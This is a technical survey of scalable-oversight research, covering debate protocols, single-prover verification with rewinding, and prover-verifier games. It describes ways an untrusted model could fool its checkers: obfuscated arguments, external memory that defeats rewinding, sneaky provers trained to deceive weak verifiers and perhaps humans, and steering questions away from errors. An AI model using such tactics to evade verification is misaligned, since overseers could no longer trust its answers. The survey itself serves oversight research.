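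A more basic limit is that the whole argument must be short enough for Alice to write out in steps that people could check. A model that has learned from millions of examples to recognize good answers may have no such argument. The debaters also need to predict human judgments accurately, because they can't consult people at every step.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for arguments too long to write out. It first appeared in 2025. Alice, the prover, splits claims into subclaims as before. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The paper compares this to code review, where a reviewer may be unable to find a bug but can still tell where one is likely and ask for more tests.

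The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws a random answer using Bob's probability. If it matches Alice's answer, she gets a small opening reward.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
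4. The protocol draws one combination using these probabilities and works out whether it would make the claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. After d rounds, a person judges the last remaining claim, and the protocol scores Bob's probability against that verdict.

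Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes rise each round, so that the human verdict at the end counts most.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument by splitting a false claim into ten subclaims, nine of them true, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and that all ten are equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. This fits his earlier view that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She now has to pick a subclaim and show that Bob's 90% is wrong. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the other, for an average gain of zero. Under the older rules, Bob had to know where the flaw was, but here Alice can expect to gain only if she knows more about it than he does.

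The same defence can work for a dishonest Bob. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, and Bob again insists that one of them is false. He is completely wrong about the main claim, but off by only ten percentage points on each subclaim. Alice can challenge only one of these small errors, so she would gain little from telling the truth, and the protocol can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one.

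Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such cases with a stability condition. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 10. Now suppose we conclude that a drug works if most studies support it, and two thirds do. Reversing that majority would require a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, to be wrong. Even if errors coincide in the most damaging way, the favourable studies must on average be wrong at least a quarter as often as the conclusion, so ρ = 4.

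With a stable argument whose subclaims she can all answer, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. For any strategy she might use, there is also a Bob who limits her average payoff to

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is an error that Bob can reduce by computing more. This upper limit doesn't require stability. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol may reject it, but instability doesn't help her pass off a false one.

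Bob's role can require a lot of computation. The paper describes his computation as a circuit that can query Alice's model at every gate, with a size that grows as q·2³ᑫ·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question. Each extra subclaim multiplies the factor 2³ᑫ by eight, so it reaches about a billion at ten subclaims. The error η must also be smaller than the reward for honesty. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that reward is 1/4,096, so 1/η² exceeds 16 million. The paper calls Bob's effort comparable to Alice's, which is reasonable only when arguments have few subclaims and few rounds.

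The theorem also doesn't provide a way to build Bob. The proof constructs him by gradient descent, a method of repeated small corrections, but each correction uses the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a suitable circuit exists, but training would still have to find it. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found the error and fixed it for the July 2026 version.

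A win in a single prover-estimator debate is very weak evidence that the answer is correct, because chance affects the payoff. The guarantee applies to a trained pair of models over many questions. If Alice's average payoff is close to the maximum when Bob has adapted to her as well as he can, she answers most questions correctly. A developer who overestimates how well Bob has adapted could mistake a dishonest Alice for an honest one.

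### Checking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that uses the same stability condition but gives a guarantee for each question. Bob's job is also much simpler. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers. If this sensitivity, ρ, is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with that one, until a person judges the last claim.

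Bob sometimes chooses certain subclaims with higher probability than others. He gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He looks for the weights with the smallest total, which is ρ. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a claim and the majority decides. At least 17 of the 66 must be wrong to change the result. Bob therefore gives each supporting paper a weight of 1/17 and the others a weight of 0, for a total of 66/17, or just under 4.

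If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would change it, so under this choice of weights those answers have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ. Bob's random choice therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong answer, which gives Alice another false claim to defend in the next round. After d rounds, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. An honest Alice always wins if her argument is sufficiently stable.

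| Alice's argument in every round | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a false answer in a five-round debate |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of papers agree, and the majority decides | 4 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Ten subclaims, all of which must be true | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, and the majority decides | 50 | 1 in 312.5 million |
| 99 subclaims, all of which must be true | 99 | 1 in 9.5 billion |

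With ρ = 4, about 4,700 debates on the same question would catch a false answer with 99% probability. That requires many human judgments, but far fewer than the 9.5 billion needed for a complete search with 99 subclaims at every step. If Alice survives all the debates, the result certifies her answer to that particular question with 99% confidence, assuming the human judgments are correct and everyone has agreed on a sound rule for combining the subclaims. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob has to keep adapting to Alice.

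Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. If every step in a tree of subclaims has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every final question is different, any checker that is right at least 90% of the time must make at least 0.8ρᵈ queries to human judgment, or about 820 in the five-round example. The protocol is "instance-optimal" in this sense. The count includes Bob's own predictions of what people would say. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one question to a real person because Bob does the full review himself.

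Bob needs no special knowledge in this protocol, not even whether Alice's answers are true, so an obfuscated argument can't confuse him and a trusted program could do his job. The debate is now something like a spot check on one model. Chen and colleagues rely on a special case of the same condition when they omit the opponent.

### Which questions have stable arguments

Stability is plausible when a conclusion depends on many pieces of evidence and a few mistakes wouldn't change it, as in a large body of medical studies. It is much less plausible for a mathematical proof or a computer program, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole, or for the legal contract, where a comma can matter. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates suggest that ordinary explanations can be fragile too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument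 and debate for the rest. That would still not cover arguments that are both fragile and informal.

*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of unsolved problems from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), predates the July 2026 correction, but most of its questions about debate still apply. AISI says that most practical arguments contain at least one unstable point, and asks whether such arguments can be made stable, as error correction makes unreliable computers reliable. For instance, a debater may have to interpret the question before giving any evidence, and a wrong interpretation would invalidate everything that follows. Under the corrected definition, a single such point does limited damage. If a conclusion needs both the right interpretation and a two-thirds majority of studies, ρ rises only from 4 to 5, but long chains of essential steps remain a problem.

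The list also includes designing protocols that restore counterarguments, which prover-estimator debate dropped. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can object only that an argument is too sensitive. Other items concern the estimator's need for more computing power than the prover, and the proof's exponential-time construction, which AISI suspects is unavoidable. Li and colleagues' protocol avoids both problems because Bob only has to calculate weights and draw at random.

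Another problem on the list is how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose 60 of 90 papers use the same faulty dataset. The stability condition allows for errors that occur together, so the mathematical result still holds. If the human judge can recognize the fault, Alice is easier to catch, because any of the 60 papers would expose her. If the judge can't, the judge will accept all 60, and more debates won't help. AISI notes that judges tend to share human biases in this way, and lists as unsolved how an estimator could keep a debate away from questions that exploit them.

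## Checking one untrusted model without an opponent

Debate protects the verifier only if one of the debaters argues for the right answer, but developers most need a check when they can't trust any of the available models. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues asked whether a verifier can use a single untrusted prover to check computations that depend on human judgment or some other oracle. They found protocols for two kinds of these computations, but an earlier result rules out a protocol that works for all such computations.

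### When every answer matters

Suppose a procedure asks an oracle a million yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is even. A prover can get the wrong output accepted by lying about just one answer. If the oracle's answers follow no pattern, the verifier can test an answer only by asking the oracle the same question. A verifier who tests 1,000 answers has a one in a thousand chance of finding the lie. Finding it two times out of three would require testing about 667,000 answers.

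In a debate, an honest opponent points out the false answer, so the verifier asks about only that answer. A verifier with a single prover doesn't get this help, because the prover has no reason to point out its own false answer.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient interactive proof works for every computation with every oracle. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, trace such results back to 1988. They add that the impossibility remains even if the protocol only needs to be sound against provers with limited computing power, so cryptography doesn't remove it. A protocol with one prover therefore has to assume something about the computation or the oracle.

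### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues mainly study computations that tolerate some wrong answers. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. For example, if 66 of 99 papers support a claim, the majority vote stays the same with up to 16 wrong answers, or about 16%.

The definition needs more care when later questions depend on earlier answers. A wrong answer may change which questions come next, and a later answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question actually asked. For example, the first question in a contract review might be which country's law applies. A mistake there can change the whole review, so the review isn't robust, even if many more questions follow.

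Robustness makes cheating harder to hide. If the true output is "no", more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong in any list that leads to "yes". A verifier who tests answers at random can expect to find a wrong one after about 1/ε attempts.

### Fixing the prover's answers

Besides spot-checking the listed answers, the verifier has to confirm that they lead to the claimed output, without reading the whole list. It also has to stop the prover from changing the list after learning which entries the verifier wants to see.

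Chen and colleagues confirm the output with an interactive proof of proximity. The verifier reads only a few entries of a long text and rejects it with high probability if more than a fraction ε of the entries would have to change to make the text valid. It may accept a nearly valid text, but this is harmless here because robustness guarantees that when the claimed output is false, the true list of questions and answers is not even nearly valid.

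The verifier doesn't have the true list, however, so it has to get the entries from the prover and test them. It checks each answer by putting the question to the oracle. It also has to confirm that the question would come up at that point in the computation. If all the questions depend only on the input, an ordinary interactive proof can establish this, because working out the questions doesn't involve the oracle.

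If questions depend on earlier answers, the protocol sorts them into levels so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels. Starting from the top, the prover gives a separate proof of proximity for each level that its questions follow from the answers below. But each proof guarantees only that some nearly correct list exists. There may be many such lists, so the prover could switch between them depending on which entries the verifier requests.

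The prover therefore has to send a checksum of each level's list at the start. Suppose, for example, that a list of numbers may contain at most one wrong entry. The checksum consists of the sum of the entries and a second sum in which each entry is multiplied by its position. Two lists that each contain at most one error can differ in at most two places. If they differ in one place, their plain sums differ. If they differ in two places, the differences may cancel in the plain sum, but then they can't cancel in the second sum, because they are multiplied by different positions. So only one list with at most one error can match the checksum.

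The checksum's length grows with the number of errors allowed. Unlike a hash, the checksum relies on no unproven assumption. Two lists that are far apart can share a checksum, but the proofs of proximity already rule out lists that are far from correct.

Computational soundness allows a simpler protocol. The prover commits to the list with a hash tree, which gives the list one fingerprint but lets the prover open single entries. It then gives a succinct argument that it knows a list that has this fingerprint and leads to the claimed output. Finally, the verifier has the prover open 2/ε random entries and queries the oracle about each. A cheating prover passes one run with probability at most one half.

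In the table below, n is the length of the input, ℓ the number of oracle questions, D the length of the longest chain of steps in the computation and d the number of levels. The protocols with statistical soundness have an error of 2^−σ. The complexity figures leave out constants, logarithmic factors, the length of each question and the cryptographic security level.

| Setting | Soundness | Verifier's time | Oracle queries by the verifier |
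|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions depend only on the input | Statistical | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε |
| Robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | Statistical | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε |
| Robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | Computational | 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Low-degree oracle, no robustness needed | Computational | n | 1 |

With a million questions, a depth of 100 and ε = 0.1, the term εℓD is ten million, while 1/ε is only ten. The verifier's computer may therefore carry out more steps than there are questions. This is still worthwhile if a person has to answer each question and the rest takes only cheap computer time.

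### Oracles that are polynomials

The last row of the table covers a different assumption. Here the computation may depend on every answer, but the oracle itself must be a polynomial of low degree. The prover commits to a polynomial G that gives the questions, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. It commits to another polynomial F that gives the answers in the same way, and proves that these answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier then picks a random point u and tests whether

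F(u) = O(G(u)),

where O is the oracle. If even one listed answer is false, the two sides are different polynomials, and they can agree at only a few points. For a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a false list passes with probability of at most about 3 in 10³¹. A single query thus catches a single lie, which random spot checks would almost certainly miss.

A person can't act as the oracle, because G(u) is usually an arbitrary element of the field rather than a real question, and the oracle has to give the polynomial's value there. Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but computing one value of the extension generally takes a pass over the entire database, so a trusted party would have to provide the values. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

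### Rewinding the model

Developers who check their own model can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question, which a verifier in a classical proof can't do. The restored model has no memory of the first question. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues used this ability to define rewindable interactive proofs.

The map-colouring example shows what rewinding adds. Suppose a prover that hasn't committed to any colours claims to have a valid three-colouring of a map that has none. If the verifier asks for the colours of France and Germany together, the prover can always name two different ones. With rewinding, the verifier asks about France, restores the prover to its earlier state and then asks about Germany. The prover's answer about Germany can't depend on whether the other question was about France or Poland. Its possible answers therefore form one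 fixed colouring, in which at least two neighbouring countries have the same colour.

Rewinding the model replaces a cryptographic commitment, so the soundness is statistical. In the protocol for robust computations, the prover first runs the computation and records every oracle answer and intermediate result. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code, so that any two different records differ in many places, and keeps the encoded record in memory. The verifier reads single symbols of it, restoring the model before each request, and uses them to check that the encoded record is close to a valid one. The verifier also picks some oracle questions at random, recovers the recorded questions and answers with the prover's help, and asks the oracle the same questions to check the recorded answers.

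The number of questions in one run is (ln 6)/ε, rounded up. For ε = 0.1 that is 18. If more than a tenth of the recorded answers are wrong, all 18 checks miss them with probability at most 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, which is below the target of 1/6. The rest of the protocol can fail in two other ways, each with probability at most 1/12, so a cheating prover passes one run with probability at most

1/6 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/3.

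After 26 runs with fresh random choices, the total error probability is at most 3⁻²⁶, below 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion). The verifier asks the oracle 468 questions in total, regardless of how many the full computation requires.

The verifier also has to read the description of the computation once, but it can reuse this work for every later input. After that, its running time depends on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. Unlike in the statistically sound protocols of Chen and colleagues, it does not grow with εℓD.

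### The experiments

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on handwritten digits. Their oracle is a classifier with the same design as the six-pixel judge in the 2018 debate experiment. The computation shows the classifier many random sets of six pixels from one image and outputs whether most of the classifier's predictions match a proposed digit. They ran this on 50 images, with 2⁸ to 2²⁶ oracle questions per image.

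| Oracle questions in the full computation | Median questions the verifier asks | Direct computation | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.00006 ms | 0.45 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 65,536 | 76 | 0.015 ms | 0.7 ms | 1.7 ms |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.1 ms | 58 ms |
| 67 million | 80 | 15.5 ms | 1.9 ms | 910 ms |

The verifier asked a median of about 76 questions at every size, far fewer than the 468 calculated above for nearly the same error. Most of the difference comes from robustness, since ε was between 0.30 and 0.32 in the experiment. The implementation also made all its checks in one run instead of repeating a weaker run. With ε = 0.1, the same single-run rule would need 270 questions.

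Checking became faster than direct computation at about seven million questions. This comparison disadvantages the protocol because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each query was only a table lookup. If every question required a person or a large model, the number of questions would matter far more than the milliseconds of computation measured here. At the larger sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation.

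The experiment measures the resources the protocol uses but gives little evidence about whether the protocol is useful. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many sets of pixels. The protocol is needed only for computations that process the answers further or use earlier answers to choose later questions, and the computations in the experiment did neither. The researchers had also selected images for which the smallest computation accepted the correct digit and had an ε of at least 1/8.

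In another test, Guan and colleagues used rewinding in place of the cryptographic commitments in Flock, an existing proof system for ordinary computations without oracles. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, cutting its time on the largest instance from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds. Part of the gain came from lowering the security level from 128 bits to 40. They justify the lower level by noting that a cheating prover gets only one attempt per execution, which the verifier sees, whereas someone forging a non-interactive proof can retry privately without limit.

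### Whether human judgments are robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment because people make mistakes, so an output that depends on just a few of their answers wouldn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people.

This doesn't work for the legal contract from doubly-efficient debate, which they also use as an example. Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages, one of which is wrong. The review should reject the contract, but changing a single answer would make it accept. If nine people judge each passage, the majority decides, and all nine notice the error, then changing the outcome takes five wrong answers out of 9,000, so the review tolerates only four. With that value of ε, the spot check in one run of the rewinding protocol would need 4,032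 human answers, whereas having one person judge every passage takes 1,000.

Redundancy makes each judgment more reliable, but the conclusion still depends on every passage. Guan and colleagues use the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records to decide which laws the company has broken. That task has the same problem if a single e-mail can prove a violation. No general method can make every computation robust with reasonable overhead, because it would produce the proofs that the impossibility result rules out. Like the stability condition in debate, the assumption fits questions where many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion.

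The verifier also has to know ε in advance. In Li and colleagues' debate protocol, the opponent rejects an argument that is too sensitive to errors. Without an opponent, robustness is assumed and nobody checks it. If a case is less robust than assumed, an honest prover still passes, but a dishonest one may pass too. Chen and colleagues require robustness for every input, which a simple majority vote can't satisfy because some votes are close. Guan and colleagues require it only for the input at hand, but in their experiment they calculated ε from the complete vote counts, which a verifier who needs the protocol wouldn't have.

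### What the prover has to know

Both papers guarantee that an honest prover always passes, but they assume that it can query the oracle as often as it likes. If the oracle is a person, the model has to predict most of the answers, as in doubly-efficient debate. The rewinding protocol rejects after a single mismatch. A model that correctly predicts people's answers 99% of the time would have an 83% chance of passing 18 checks, but less than a 1% chance of passing all 468. A rule that tolerates a few mismatches could avoid this, but it would require more questions. The definition also treats the oracle as a fixed function, whereas people may answer the same question differently on different days.

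Someone also has to write down the procedure for the computation. An accepted proof certifies only that this procedure, given the oracle's true answers, produces the claimed output, so the output can still be wrong if the procedure overlooks something. Chen and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the procedure but lacks the resources to carry it out. They list tasks that people don't know how to do at all as an open problem, and those are among the tasks developers would most like to oversee.

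### Memory outside the snapshot

Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if a cheating prover has external storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. Suppose that, before being rewound, the model in the map example writes "France: red" to a file. When the next question is about Germany, it can read the file and name another colour. Its answers then don't amount to a fixed colouring, so the proof of soundness no longer holds.

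A web service, a shared cache or another running model could serve the same purpose as the file. The verifier has to cut off all such channels or restore them together with the model, and the snapshot must include the source of the model's random numbers. A developer who runs the model in a sealed environment can do this. It is much harder when the model is an agent that needs the internet to do its work, and a customer who reaches the model only through a company's servers can't do it without relying on the company. The published timings also leave out the time needed for saving and restoring, although each restore of a large model means copying its state.

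### When the human verifier makes mistakes

In the protocols described so far, human judgments define what is correct, and a computer does the verification. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead analyses a person who may make mistakes when checking a claim that is objectively true or false. The person questions a single model, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

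Two error rates describe each round. The first, q, is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The second is 1 − c, where c is the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every botched check lets the false claim pass, so the probability of passing a round is at most

1 − c(1 − q).

To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, the person continues until the product of these bounds over all rounds falls below 0.05. This works whatever strategy the model uses and doesn't require the rounds to be independent. But each additional round gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

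In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer checks randomly chosen requirements against the records. Suppose there are 100 requirements, only one of which may be violated, and the organizer carries out 99% of checks correctly. Then q is 0.99, and the organizer needs 302 checks to reach the 5% target. Even if the model always answers well, the guaranteed probability that a correct schedule passes all 302 checks is only about 5%. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would take less work and would find the conflict with 99% probability.

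If every false claim violates at least 30% of the requirements, as robustness would ensure, nine checks are enough. A true claim passes all nine with a probability of at least 91%. Robustness also protects true claims from human error, because it keeps the review short.

Zhang and colleagues also ask when several small checks are better than one large one. In their example, a person either multiplies two matrices directly or uses the same total effort for five Freivalds checks, each of which misses a wrong product at most half the time. The person should accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. The five checks meet both targets, accepting at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91.1% of true ones. Direct multiplication accepts up to 6.2% of false claims, because the person may make a mistake in the long calculation. These figures depend on assumed values for mental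 load. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, it also meets both targets, with 3.4% and 96.6%.

People want to ask follow-up questions about whatever looks suspicious, and a model can steer such a conversation away from its errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest mixing these questions with random checks and counting only the random ones when calculating q. This does not establish c, which has to hold even when the person is tired and the model words its answers to cause mistakes. Their simulations used a second language model as the verifier, so they provide no estimate of how often people would carry out the checks correctly.

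## Training a model to convince a weaker checker

In the protocols described so far, a researcher writes the verifier's instructions for checking a claim in advance. For most questions people ask a model, nobody knows how to write such instructions. In a prover-verifier game, both players are neural networks, and developers train them against each other so that the verifier learns to tell good arguments from bad ones.

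### Payoffs and the order of moves

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier, which is the weaker network, receives the question and a single message from the prover, then gives a probability v that the answer is yes. The prover's loss is −log v, which is lowest when v is 1, whatever the true answer. The verifier's loss is −log v if the answer is yes and −log(1 − v) if it is no, so it is lowest when the verifier gives the correct answer a probability of 1. The two losses are identical when the true answer is yes, which encourages completeness, and conflict when it is no, which encourages soundness.

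Training should end in an equilibrium, where neither player can reduce its loss by changing its strategy. A strategy is a rule for responding to any question, in practice the network's weights. Anil and colleagues examined eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players learn the question.

| Order | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | What can go wrong |
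|---|---|---|
| The verifier chooses before the prover and before either learns the question (two versions) | Yes | |
| Both choose at once, then learn the question | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| The prover chooses, then the verifier, then they learn the question | No | The prover sends useless messages |
| The verifier learns the question before choosing (four versions) | No | The verifier's strategy can simply be the right answer, with no checking |

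A prover that chooses first has a reason to be uninformative. Suppose the right answer is yes half the time. If the prover's messages contain no information, the verifier can do no better than say "yes" with probability one half, and the prover's loss is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If the messages let the verifier recognize the right answer with 99% confidence, the prover loses almost nothing on true claims but 4.6 on false ones, for an average of 2.3. But a verifier that chooses first has to expect the most persuasive possible message on every question. Accepting even one false proof would increase its loss, so its best choice is a sound and complete rule.

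This result assumes that the verifier can learn a rule that makes no mistakes. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, prove that the result can fail without this assumption. They construct a game that has a valid protocol with some probability of error, but whose equilibrium is not valid. Soundness has to hold for every input, but the verifier in this game minimizes its average loss. If one input is much more common than the others, the verifier does best by getting that input right, even if it gets others wrong.

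In their main experiment, Anil and colleagues used small images, each containing a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier had to name the colour but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When the plus had the wrong colour, the prover sent the coordinates of the most misleading patch, and the verifier rejected it.

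The verifier might have reached high accuracy in training by learning to recognize a "tell", some accidental difference between the prover's messages about true and false claims. Anil and colleagues therefore tested it in two more ways. They froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it, and they used an optimization algorithm to search directly for messages that would fool it. On a measure of soundness from 0 to 1, the verifier scored 1.0 in the first test and 0.99 in the second. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated scored 0 in both.

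### OpenAI's legibility experiment

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) applied the game to language models and tested whether arguments that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. The prover wrote solutions to school mathematics word problems, and the verifier scored how likely each solution was to be correct. Both models were from the GPT-4 family, but pretraining the prover had taken about 1,000 times as much computation.

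In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers first trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimized ones.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained a prover and a verifier in repeated rounds:

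1. They trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover with instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their original weights and began the next round.

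In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the third round calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is right, but the solution multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three.

When the reward gave priority to whether the answer fitted the prover's role, the helpful and sneaky provers developed recognizably different styles. The verifier could then rely on style, the kind of cue that Anil and colleagues had worried about. Penalizing every solution with a below-average verifier score, whether or not its answer fitted the role, worked better. With this reward, a very small classifier could still tell the two provers apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last.

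The researchers tested the verifiers by training new provers only to fool them, using three different rewards. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining computation. When the verifier had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until the fourth round.

The size gap also affected training. Training worked much the same when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, it became unstable and produced poor solutions. With equal computation, the verifier stopped becoming more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that other training settings would have worked better at these extremes.

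### What the human checkers could and couldn't do

In the main human trial, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution and made nearly 16,000 judgments. Over the training rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they judged the original model's, although the trained prover solved many more problems.

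This legibility reduced accuracy. The helpful prover improved only half as much as a model trained for correct answers alone, a difference OpenAI's researchers called a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone.

The main trial measured how well people recognize a helpful model's mistakes and didn't include the sneaky prover's solutions, so it provides no evidence that people can resist deliberate deception. The only evidence on this comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, whose accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed. If the decline was real, the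 training that made the small verifier harder to fool also made the prover better at fooling people. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that, in their own work too, a prover that practises misleading a weak model may also become better at manipulating humans.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might come from using the same text to solve the problem and to explain the solution. They proposed letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its reasoning into a readable proof. This would also avoid putting pressure on the first model's reasoning, which they feared might teach it to hide its intentions.

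Kim and Lee tested this idea with a solver and a separate translator. They trained the solver only for accuracy, then froze its weights. The translator had to keep the solver's answer and write a solution that convinced the verifier. In its sneaky role, the translator instead argued for a wrong answer, and the researchers gave it the right answer so that it could avoid it.

The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right and the translator got 56.9%, while a prover trained in the ordinary game got only 22.3%. This is good evidence that a translator can preserve a solver's accuracy, but the comparison probably exaggerates the tax because the ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low score. They also used small, older models and didn't test the solutions on people, so it's unclear how much more legible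 the translator made them.

A translated proof may be very different from the way the solver reached its answer. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to check whether a mathematical answer is right. It matters more if the goal is to learn why a model recommends something, because a sound argument for a recommendation may not be the model's reason for making it.

### Neural interactive proofs

Anil and colleagues' game allows only one message, so the verifier can't ask questions. Hammond and Adam-Day developed a common framework for games with more provers, verifiers and rounds, including debate, which they treat as a game with two opposing provers. The framework specifies who can send messages to whom, in what order, and what each player tries to achieve.

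| Game | Provers | Exchange | Problems it can settle in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | One | One message | NP |
| Debate | Two opponents | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover version | Two that can't communicate with each other | Many rounds | NEXP |

NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Two provers help because the verifier can question them separately and compare their answers. Like the debate theorem, these classes assume provers with unlimited computing power, so we can't use them to predict what a trained model will achieve.

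The two new games also have zero-knowledge versions, which could help prevent users from copying a model by questioning it. These versions add a second verifier, which tries to extract extra information from the prover, and a simulator, which tries to imitate the conversation between that verifier and the prover without the prover's help. The prover does better when the imitation is closer.

Hammond and Adam-Day also changed the payoffs. In their basic game, the verifier's loss is its highest error probability on any true claim plus its highest error probability on any false one, so a rare input counts as much as a common one. With this loss, the approximate equilibria in which the verifier chooses first are exactly the valid interactive proofs. But nobody can calculate the worst case over all possible inputs, and they used ordinary training methods in their experiments instead.

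The first experiment used 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 nodes. The prover tried to convince the verifier that the two graphs were the same apart from their labels. When the verifier could ask questions, it learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly, while the other games brought no improvement. A simple strategy for the verifier is to pick a random node in one graph and ask the prover for the matching node in the other. The one-message game rules this out, and the two-prover games made it harder to learn. The result shows that networks can discover a useful way of asking questions, but this task has an unusually simple solution.

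In the second experiment, GPT-4o tried to persuade the smaller GPT-4o-mini that a program solved a given problem. The dataset had 4,877 programming problems, each with one correct program and one in which GPT-4o-mini had planted a subtle bug. The median bug changed seven characters. Over eight rounds, the researchers retrained the models on their successful conversations.

The two new question-and-answer games increased the verifier's accuracy by about 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. They also reduced the number of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. Debate did less well at first, partly because the verifier rejected too many programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that it is easier to argue that a program has one bug than that it has none.

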